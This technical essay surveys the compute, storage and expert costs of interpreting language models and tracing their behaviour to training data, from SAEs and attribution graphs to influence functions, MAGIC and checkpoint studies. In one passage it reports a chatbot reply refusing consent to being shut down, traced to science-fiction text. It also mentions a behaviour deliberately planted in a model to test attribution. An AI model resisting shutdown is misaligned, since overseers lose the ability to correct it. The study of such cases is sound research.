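
Gemma Scope used 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. If a developer used the same share to interpret a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, interpretation would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the common estimate for training GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10²⁵).

That number is probably far too high for most purposes. Google DeepMind spread Gemma Scope's compute over models of three sizes, so dividing it by the training cost of one of them exaggerates the share. It also trained SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models, in several sizes and with several levels of sparsity, so that other researchers could choose among them. A developer with one question about one model could manage with much less:

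| What the developer trains | Share of Gemma 2 9B's training compute | Same share of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE with 131,072 latents | 0.01% | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 28,000 |
| One such SAE at each of 126 places | 1.3% | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 million |
| One cross-layer transcoder without sparse kernels | 1.6% | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.5 million |
| As much as all of Gemma Scope | 15% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42 million |

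All of these are estimates. The SAE rows use the formula above with 8 billion training tokens, and the transcoder row uses Ameisen and colleagues' figure.

The extrapolation also assumes that the compute needed to interpret a model rises in proportion to the compute used to train it. The SAEs used 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 8 trillion on which Google trained Gemma 2 9B, and there's no obvious reason why an SAE should need more text because the model had more. If a developer trained a model on five times as much text and the SAEs still used 8 billion tokens, their share of the compute would fall to a fifth of what it was.

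On the other hand, a more capable model probably represents more features, and a dictionary large enough to cover them will take more resources. Even a dictionary of 30 million latents left more than a fifth of the variation in Claude 3.5 Haiku's layer outputs unexplained. The 15% figure comes from one extensive project, and nobody knows what resources a complete description of a frontier model would take, or whether SAEs could produce one with any amount of resources.

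Developers also release new versions of their models, which need new dictionaries. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues adjusted the SAEs they had trained on the original versions instead of starting from scratch. An update therefore takes less compute than a first attempt.

### Will these costs fall?

Storage costs could fall a great deal. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether an SAE needs fresh activations throughout training. They trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B for a fixed number of steps. Some runs used new activations at every step, while others made up to 128 passes over a smaller stored set.

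Very small sets of stored activations gave poor results, but beyond a certain size, adding more distinct activations hardly helped. An SAE with 16,000 latents, trained on 1.28 billion tokens, did about as well with 20 million stored activations used 64 times each as with a new activation for every token. This reduced storage from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB. An SAE with 128,000 latents needed 160 million activations, an eightfold reduction in storage. At this training length, doubling the number of latents roughly doubled the number of activations required.

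Compute falls by less, because the SAE still goes through as many training steps. Training takes about 0.8 billion operations per token for the smaller SAE and 6.4 billion for the larger one, while running Llama takes about 16 billion. Reusing activations would cut total compute by a factor of about 16 for the small SAE, but only 2.7 for the large one. Researchers who already share stored activations among many SAEs would save even less. These figures are idealised, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

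They also fitted a formula to their 96 main runs:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N^(−0.477)

EV is the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE accounts for. D is the number of latents in thousands, and N is the number of training activations in millions, with repeated ones counting for less. The two subtracted terms are the losses from too few latents and too little data. Halving the loss from too few latents takes about 4.2 times as many latents, and halving the loss from too little data takes about 4.3 times as much data. Training compute depends on the product of the number of latents and the amount of data, so halving both losses takes about 18 times as much compute.

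According to the formula, even an unlimited budget would leave 24% of the variation unexplained. This limit is an extrapolation for SAEs with an average of 32 active latents per token at one layer of one model. Allowing more active latents would let the SAEs explain more of the variation but make the descriptions longer. Storage and dictionaries of a given quality are getting cheaper, but a much more accurate dictionary remains expensive.

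Training SAEs on less data may also make them less likely to find the same latents each time. Koriagin and colleagues checked their SAEs mainly by reconstruction, along with label scores and a few other tests, and found no sharp drop in quality at the recommended sizes. But Ghosh and colleagues had found that SAEs trained on less data could reconstruct activations nearly as well while containing mostly different latents. Someone who needs a specific latent should check for it before discarding most of the data.

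### Labelling latents at 20 cents each

Labelling and testing the latents in a trained dictionary also costs money. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the cost of having a language model test the latents of an SAE for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. In each test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw five stretches of protein, four of which activated the latent to a similar degree, and had to pick the odd one out.

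Testing 141 latents took 5,640 requests, about 40 per latent, and cost $28.76. At about $0.20 per latent, testing all 2,048 latents in the SAE would cost roughly $420. The judge picked the odd one out at least half the time for only 17 latents, so the total cost was $1.69 per latent that passed.

At $0.20 per latent, testing 30 million latents, as many as in Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku, would cost about $6 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but it would be a large sum for a university. The $0.20 covers testing whether a latent's examples have something in common, but not writing a description. Each description takes one request, so if that request cost as much as one of the 40 tests, 30 million descriptions would cost about $150,000. Protein data with biological annotations may also need longer or shorter prompts than ordinary text, and the price is for one language model,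 with a discount for requests that can wait.

Few people would need to test every latent. Testing a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to judge a dictionary's overall quality and would cost about $200. Testing every latent in a single attribution graph with 55 nodes would cost about $11. A complete catalogue, at the $6 million price, would matter most to someone looking for a dangerous latent without knowing where to look.

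Cutting the cost per test can ruin the results. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's replies to 16 tokens, its accuracy was only 17% on latents that detected one amino acid, slightly worse than guessing. With a limit of 512 tokens, its accuracy was 97%. The longer replies make up about two-thirds of the total cost.

The money may also buy less than it seems to. A simple rule that needs no language model and compares only the highlighted amino acids picked the odd one out in 36.3% of tests, compared with 34.3% for the judge, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. The judge's prompt instructed it to start from the amino acids, which probably made its results more like the rule's, and the study covered only one layer of one unusual model. Still, the result suggests trying a simple rule before paying for millions of requests.

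Researchers can save money by testing only promising latents, but they may lose some of the most interesting ones. Jedryszek and Crook kept only latents that reappeared in SAEs trained from other starting values. This lowered the cost per passing latent from $1.69 to $0.33, not counting the extra SAEs, but it threw out four of the five latents that detected functional sites in proteins, including every one for zinc-binding sites. A second filter, for latents that responded mostly to one amino acid, kept four of the five functional-site latents and needed only one SAE. However, the researchers had chosen this filter after looking at the same data.

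### Seconds of computing and hours of reading

Once a transcoder exists, building a graph for a short prompt takes little compute. The software needs roughly one backward pass through the original model for each active latent. With 235 active latents per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, a 20-token prompt needs about 4,700 passes. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, an H100 at half its maximum speed would run them all in about three seconds.

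A prompt 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times as much compute, because it has 100 times as many active latents and each backward pass covers 100 times as many tokens. For 2,000 tokens, the three-second computation would take more than nine hours. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this by starting from the model's answer and following only the most influential latents backwards.

Expert time is usually the larger expense. Pruning keeps only about one in 500 of a graph's arrows, but the result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues' attempts to explain a prompt succeeded about one time in four, so if each attempt takes an expert two hours, one good explanation takes a working day. At that rate, trying 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and yield about 250 explanations.

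A company can't quickly solve this by hiring, because few people have done such work at scale. The paper that introduced attribution graphs has 27 authors, and its acknowledgments also include the teams who trained the models and ran Anthropic's computing cluster. The Gemma Scope 2 paper has six authors. Five also worked on the first Gemma Scope, and the sixth worked on Anthropic's attribution graphs. Author lists are a poor measure of a whole field, but these three projects evidently relied on a small group of experienced people.

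Most researchers also lack access to the models that matter most. Anthropic's staff could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because the company holds its parameters. Outsiders can't collect activations from a proprietary model, however much money or skill they have. Draye and colleagues note that leading companies don't release their software for training cross-layer transcoders either. Outsiders therefore study open models, often with dictionaries that a company has paid for. Google DeepMind releases both Gemma Scope collections for free, so a student can download in minutes an SAE that took 100 TiB of stored activations to train. But the collections only cover models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a finding about Gemma may not hold for a much larger model.

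### How much of the work language models can do

Language models already do most of the repetitive reading. For Gemma Scope 2, a language model wrote the labels and tested them by predicting which texts would activate each latent. In the protein study, a language model wrote the descriptions and took the odd-one-out tests, and Draye and colleagues' software can use one to write explanations for a whole transcoder. Without this automation, dictionaries with millions of latents would be almost useless, because a person spending one minute on each of 30 million latents would need about 250 working years.

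Checking the descriptions is harder to automate. Jedryszek and Crook compared the judge model's descriptions of the 17 passing latents with known biology. Its claims about which amino acid a latent detected were all correct, which is unsurprising because the amino acids were highlighted in its prompt. Its claims about the context, such as a zinc-binding site, matched known biology in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. A mismatch doesn't always prove a description wrong, but a user who trusted all 16 would probably have accepted several false ones.

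To run these checks, the researchers had to decide by hand which entries in a protein database matched each description. Most latents in a language model have no such reference, so a researcher must design an experiment, for example by suppressing the latent and watching the output. Ameisen and colleagues also had to group the latents in their graphs by hand. In these projects, language models now describe single latents, but people still decide which latents belong together and whether a description is true. Jedryszek and Crook hope to automate their matching step next, so that software could propose, test and revise a description without human help.

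## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

Training data attribution estimates how a model's output would have changed if the developer had left out a certain training example. Reliable estimates would reduce training-opacity by linking particular documents to particular behaviour.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. However, each retraining tests only one example, and a single corpus can contain hundreds of millions. The results also vary with the model's random starting values and the order of the data, both set by a number called the seed. To average out this variation, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small language model, GPT-2 small, with 50 seeds. Each seed needed one run on all the data and 50 runs that each left out one example, so measuring the effect of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs. Attribution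 methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if a training example counted slightly more or less, rather than if it were removed. Statisticians developed the idea decades ago, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and suppose training finds the θ that minimises the sum of the losses over all examples. Now give one example, m, a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

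Σ ∇L(z, θ) + ε ∇L(m, θ) = 0

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of derivatives that training uses to update the parameters. When ε changes slightly, θ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(m) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying by the gradient for the query, the output that someone wants to explain, gives the effect on the query's loss:

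influence of m on the query = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

The last factor, ∇L(m), measures how sensitive the example's loss is to each parameter. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the total loss curves steeply, because a larger one would raise the loss on the other examples too much. ∇L(query) measures how much the parameter change affects the query's loss. A negative result means that extra weight on the example would lower the query's loss, making that output more likely. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1, so the predicted change in the query's loss has the opposite sign.

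The smallest possible case is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each value x. The best fit is the mean, 4, and removing the 10 moves it to 2. The influence function estimates this change from the gradient for the 10, which is 4 − 10 = −6, and from H, which is 4 because each of the four losses has a second derivative of 1. Extra weight on the 10 moves the fit up at a rate of 6/4 = 1.5 per unit, so the estimated fit without the 10 is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

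The estimate is too small because it assumes the fit changes at a constant rate. The exact fit is (16 + 10ε)/(4 + ε), whose slope is 1.5 at ε = 0 and gets steeper as ε falls to −1. The estimate also ignores the change in curvature. The 10 supplied a quarter of it, so removing the 10 reduces H to 3, and 6/3 gives the true change of 2. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% here and 99.9% for a thousand numbers. Since every estimate is too small by the same factor, the error does not change the ranking of the examples.

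Influence functions have worse problems with neural networks, because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum and could have ended in many different places. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) acknowledges earlier findings that the estimates match real retraining poorly. It adopts a reinterpretation in which influence functions estimate how the parameters would respond if they stayed close to their trained values. The mathematics then holds, but for a narrower question than what retraining would produce. If leaving out some data would have prevented a circuit from forming, an influence function would probably miss that effect.

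### From one parameter to billions

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers used to avoid writing it out by solving iteratively for the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient, which could take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much compute as a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature mainly with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices contain about 34 million numbers, while the exact matrix would contain about 280 trillion. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes how the software computes the query's part of the formula once, then multiplies it by the gradient of each candidate example. Most of the remaining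 work is computing those gradients. Grosse and colleagues shared them among dozens of queries and used a keyword filter to choose promising candidates.

This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. These results are suggestive, but the researchers checked their estimates against the narrower question rather than against retraining, and they searched only a fraction of the training data.

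*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Two shortened gradients have roughly the same inner product as the originals, and the formula uses only these inner products.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to a whole pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a language model first trains. Its method, TrackStar, reduced the gradient of each of 365 million examples to 65,536 numbers and stored them for all future queries. At two bytes per number, these would take about 48 terabytes, while the full gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model would take almost 6 million terabytes. Computing the gradients requires one more pass over the corpus. The model had trained on the corpus twice, so by a simple estimate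 this pass takes roughly half as much compute as training did.

Retraining the model to test the results was not feasible at this scale, so Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one extra training step on each example they retrieved and measured whether it became more likely to state the fact in the query. TrackStar's examples had more effect than those found by BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, but BM25 was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Many influential passages only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. Finding evidence for a claim therefore requires a different search from finding out why the model made it, although the two sets of results became more alike as models and training data grew.

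The study also shows that small tests can be misleading. When TRAK picked from about 300 candidate sentences, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. It scored 0.001 when all 19.6 million sentences were candidates.

### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence without using H or assuming that training reached a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one formula that converts the weights on the examples into the final output, and differentiates that formula.

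A run with two updates shows the idea. Start the fit at 0, let it see 10 and then 2, and let each update move it halfway towards the number it sees. It moves to 5 and then to 3.5. With weights w₁ on the 10 and w₂ on the 2, the result is

θ = 5w₁ − 0.5w₂(5w₁ − 2)

When both weights are 1, the derivative with respect to w₁ is 2.5, and skipping the 10 lowers the result by that amount, to 1. If the order of the numbers is reversed, the fit ends at 5.5 and the influence of the 10 is 4.5, so the method takes the order of the data into account. Its predictions can still be wrong when several examples are removed together. The derivative for the 2 is −1.5, so the method predicts that skipping both would give 3.5 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, but without any data the fit would stay at 0.

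For a real network, the software applies the chain rule to every update, from the last back to the first. Saving the model's state after each update would take too much space, so the software saves only some states, called checkpoints, and recomputes the rest. In practice, explaining one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with its predictions. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and 0 is no better than guessing. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Google's Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's scores fell when the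 researchers removed more of the data, as we would expect from the two-update example.

The result for Gemma covers only the fine-tuning examples, not the far larger amount of text in its original training. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth at the start. One remedy is to begin attribution only after the first few hundred training steps.

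MAGIC takes a great deal of compute when there are many queries, because each needs its own backward pass through training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by having each one measure a weighted combination of queries, then estimating the separate influences from these combinations. On a language model with 92 million parameters, running a separate pass for each of 500 queries scored 0.995. Their method scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. It beat the alternatives that used the same number of passes, but lost most of MAGIC's advantage.

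### Accuracy and cost on one GPU

Methods that need less computation also work backwards through training but approximate each step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that a major source of error was using the wrong update rule. The usual formulas are for plain gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times a learning rate. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's update.

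Deng and colleagues' corrected version, AdamW-influence, raised the rank correlation with real retraining from 0.43 to 0.83 in one test on GPT-2. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at a very low learning rate, but the correlation was only 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher. Errors grow with the size of the updates and with the number of updates that follow the example.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a single Nvidia B200 GPU. They trained each model for 16 updates on 512 short passages, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the real effects of leaving out those passages, and the time it needed to explain 64 queries, not counting training. SOURCE is an older method that splits training into segments and approximates each one.

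| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 (1,265 s) | Too large for the GPU | Too large for the GPU |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 (1,137 s) | Too large for the GPU | Too large for the GPU |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (846 s) | 0.28 (28,026 s) | Too large for the disk |
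| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (289 s) | 0.37 (368 s) |

A correlation of 0.63 for a 7-billion-parameter model in under three minutes is useful, but the test covered only 16 updates, a tiny fraction of a real training run, and accuracy tends to fall as runs get longer. The computation required also grows with the corpus. On a 110-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues' software processed 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second on four H200 GPUs, using a compressed form of EK-FAC. At that rate, scoring a corpus of 160 billion tokens would take about 62,000 GPU-hours. This is an extrapolation from a short test, and leading models train on far more text.

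A developer can avoid some of this computation by recording gradients during training, when the computer calculates them anyway. The resulting scores can then guide training during the run. In one fine-tuning test on a 1-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring half of every batch. The model's perplexity on the target task, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 6.31 to 5.11, but each step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how well it supports such decisions, compared with other methods that use the same amount of compute. It adds that the examples that influenced the model most in the past may not be the best ones to use next.

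### Long runs and different seeds

Near-perfect scores for fine-tuning did not carry over to a full training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and applied MAGIC to the whole run of a model with 86 million parameters. As the software worked backwards, the numbers it carried grew by 0.4–0.5% per update. A number that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per update exceeds the limit of the usual 32-bit format after about 18,000 updates, and this run had 30,518. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow, but the resulting scores had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with real retraining, which could easily be chance.

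MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues used it on a 152-million-parameter model, attributing 100 updates at a time from four different checkpoints, and the typical correlation was at least 0.86 at each. A developer may therefore be able to find out which examples mattered during a particular stage of training, but adding up all the stages to explain the finished model remains an unsolved problem.

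Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because of the random seed, so part of a model's behaviour doesn't come from the data, and no data attribution method can explain that part. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the retraining results used to test these methods are also noisy, so a method that agrees with them better isn't necessarily better at finding the right examples.

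Ilyas and Engstrom analyse one specific model, keeping the starting values and the order of the data fixed so that only the removed examples differ between runs. Someone interested in the training method in general can repeat the analysis with several random seeds and average the results.

Lee and colleagues' results show why it matters which of these questions a person asks. They scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09). But patterns for whole types of data were stable. Worked examples and basic arithmetic facts appeared about twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

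The researchers then removed whole types of data to measure each type's overall effect. After they deleted the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, and after they deleted the same amount of text at random, it solved 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the effect. Developers can use results like these to help choose data for the next model, but should not rely on a single document's score from one run.

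### When a model produces its own training data

Attribution is even harder for reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models after pretraining. The model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Leaving out one rollout changes the model, which then generates different rollouts. This violates the usual counterfactual's assumption that the rest of the training data stays fixed.

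Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour whose cause was known, because he had planted it in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during this kind of training. Some methods seemed to find the responsible steps, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance. On two of three seeds, this ranking matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. One signal, from the gradients of the words that triggered the behaviour, held up on all three seeds.

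*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter rollouts and reports that this improves training. Such a filter can be useful even if its scores partly reflect something like gradient size. But the scores would need to beat Nautiyal's simple control before they could be used to explain where a behaviour came from.

### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data for passages that share exact wording with the model's output. It was built for OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and covers trillions of training tokens. It does not estimate how the output would have differed if those passages had been left out of training.

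OLMoTrace searches the corpus using a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A computer can find a phrase in this list by repeatedly halving the range, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. This takes about 42 comparisons for four trillion tokens. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the model's output that appear word for word in the corpus, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25.

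A match between a model's output and a text in its training data proves that the model was trained on the text, but not that the text affected the output. If a phrase appears in 10,000 documents, removing any one of them would probably change nothing. Conversely, Grosse and colleagues estimated that a scene with a spaceship's computer influenced a model's reply about being shut down, even though the two shared little wording.

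Exact matching also fails after small edits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

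The location of the matches is sometimes informative. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the moral judgments of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and found little copied text overall. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. The decisions are therefore unlikely to be simple copies, but this result doesn't show which training examples shaped them.

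### Who can use these methods

EK-FAC and TrackStar need the training examples they rank and the model's parameters, which they use to compute gradients. MAGIC and AdamW-influence also need the order of the data, the learning rates and the optimizer's running averages at each step. A developer who did not save these has to repeat the run exactly. OLMoTrace needs only the model's output and an index of the corpus, so it could work on a model whose parameters are secret if the developer let someone search the data.

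Outsiders who can't read a commercial model's activations also can't compute its gradients, and they seldom have its training data. Independent researchers therefore work mainly with models whose developers release both the parameters and the data, such as OLMo, or trace behaviour only to the data they used in their own fine-tuning. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that attribution at scale takes a lot of engineering, and they released the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, so researchers no longer have to write all the software themselves.

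Writers and artists who want credit or payment for their contribution to a model are in a weaker position. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses paying them by Shapley value, which averages how much a person's data adds to many combinations of the other data. Calculating it exactly requires training the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data. This is impractical for a large language model, so creators would have to accept an estimate, and usually only the developer could compute one.

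## Recording and studying a model as it is trained

The most accurate attribution methods depend on records that a developer has to save while the model trains. These records include checkpoints, which also let researchers watch new abilities develop.

### What a complete record contains

Someone with a complete record could repeat any part of a training run and get the same numbers. The table gives estimates of what this takes for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

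| What to keep | Why | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The training text, in order | Shows which examples each update used | 4 TB per trillion tokens |
| Code, software versions and settings | Make it possible to repeat the calculations | A few gigabytes |
| Random seeds | Recreate the starting values and other random choices | A few bytes |
| Parameters | Let researchers run the model as it was at that moment | 14 GB per checkpoint |
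| Parameters and optimizer state | Let training resume from that moment | 84 GB per checkpoint |
| Attempts and scores from reinforcement learning | Show which behaviour training rewarded | 40 GB per million attempts of 10,000 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Generate and score new attempts | Varies widely |

At two bytes per parameter, 150 checkpoints take about 2 TB. Saving the parameters after every one of 500,000 updates would take 7 petabytes (PB), or 7,000 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, that much disk space would cost $140,000. Google DeepMind stored far more data, about 110 PB, for Gemma Scope 2.

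The parameters alone are enough for studying the model, but continuing its training exactly also requires AdamW's two running averages for each parameter. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of each parameter too. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, a full checkpoint takes 84 GB, and 500,000 of them would take 42 PB.

A developer can avoid saving every step by recomputing the missing ones. With 150 evenly spaced full checkpoints, a researcher could recreate any moment by repeating at most 3,300 updates, which is less than 1% of the run. But the computer has to repeat the arithmetic exactly. It rounds after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. GPUs often add numbers in an unpredictable order, and the differences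 can grow over many updates. To prevent this, the developer needs software that fixes the order, which may run more slowly.

Even with enough disk space, reinforcement learning is hard to record because its environments are programs that may use websites, tools or other models, all of which can change after the run. A useful record therefore needs frozen copies of these, or at least a log of what they returned. It should also include which version of the model produced each attempt, since developers often generate attempts with slightly outdated parameters to keep their GPUs busy.

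### Is a history harder to summarise than a model?

Søgaard argues that a training history is much harder to summarise than a finished model. He counts at least m × n² interactions to summarise for a network with n parameters trained on m batches. For 7 billion parameters and 500,000 batches, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ interactions, compared with 7 × 10⁹ parameters in the finished model.

This count seems far too high. Each update changes at most n parameters, so the whole history of the parameters consists of m × n numbers, or 3.5 × 10¹⁵. These numbers aren't independent, because the starting values, data and code determine all of them. With a trillion tokens of text, those three take up about 4 TB, roughly 300 times the size of the finished model.

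A recipe for reproducing a model's training doesn't explain why the training went as it did, though. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions with a ball on the peak of a roof, where a slight difference decides which side it rolls down. A complete record of the ball's path wouldn't show how a different push would have changed it.

Søgaard suggests predicting the finished model, or only its performance, from a few dozen characteristics of the training data. This would make the summary much shorter but leave out the individual training steps. How much can be left out depends on whether the training history follows simple patterns, which researchers can look for by comparing checkpoints.

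### Sudden changes and their gradual causes

Two older results show what checkpoints can reveal. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Each attention layer in a language model has several attention heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the model predict "Sally" the next time it reaches "Aunt".

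Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed within a short period early in training. During the same period, the loss curve had a bump and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Experiments on small models supported the idea that the heads caused this improvement. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

The second result concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They found that the network represented numbers as angles and combined them with the identity

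cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/113. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is at 270° and five hours are 150°. The sum is 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. For one measure, they removed the clock method's contribution and recorded how much worse the network did on its training examples. The drop in performance grew steadily while the network was still failing on new examples, so the method was developing long before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. These measures could not have predicted the improvement the first time, because the researchers had to understand the finished network before they could design them.

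In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) took a similar approach with a real language model. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, learned to close nested brackets. For example, the correct closing bracket after "( [" is "]". Pythia has 154 public checkpoints, saved before training, after updates 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then after every 1,000 updates up to 143,000.

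Ji and colleagues first found a circuit of 26 components, out of 144 attention heads and layers of neurons. They tested it by removing the part of certain components' output that kept track of open brackets. This cut the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size hardly changed it.

They then examined the earlier checkpoints. Before any training, a linear probe on an early layer could already account for 86% of the variation in how deeply the brackets were nested. For the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, that share rose from 3% to 68% during training. Someone who had probed only the finished model might have concluded that it had learned to represent both.

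### Following latents from one checkpoint to the next

A probe follows one property that a researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find many properties at once, but an SAE trained on the finished model may not work on earlier versions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this on Pythia-160M's unembedding, the matrix that converts the model's last activations into a score for each possible next token. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs trained on each of 32 checkpoints could reconstruct them but needed many more active latents, and nothing linked a latent in one SAE to a latent in the next.

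A crosscoder solves the second problem by using one set of latents for several checkpoints. For checkpoint c, it reconstructs the activations as

x̂(c) = W(c) f + b(c)

All checkpoints share the latent activations f, but each has its own decoder W(c). A latent can therefore represent the same feature across checkpoints even if the model changes the direction it uses for that feature.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow linguistic features through pretraining. It compares the lengths of a latent's directions in each checkpoint's decoder. If a late checkpoint's share of the combined length is 0.9 when compared with an early one, the feature probably developed between them. A share near 0.5 suggests that both checkpoints have the feature. Because a model may represent something before it uses it, the method also estimates how much removing a latent would affect performance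 on a task.

A short direction in an early decoder is weak evidence that the model lacked the feature. The sparsity penalty makes crosscoders, like SAEs, miss weak features, so a feature may exist for some time before the crosscoder includes it.

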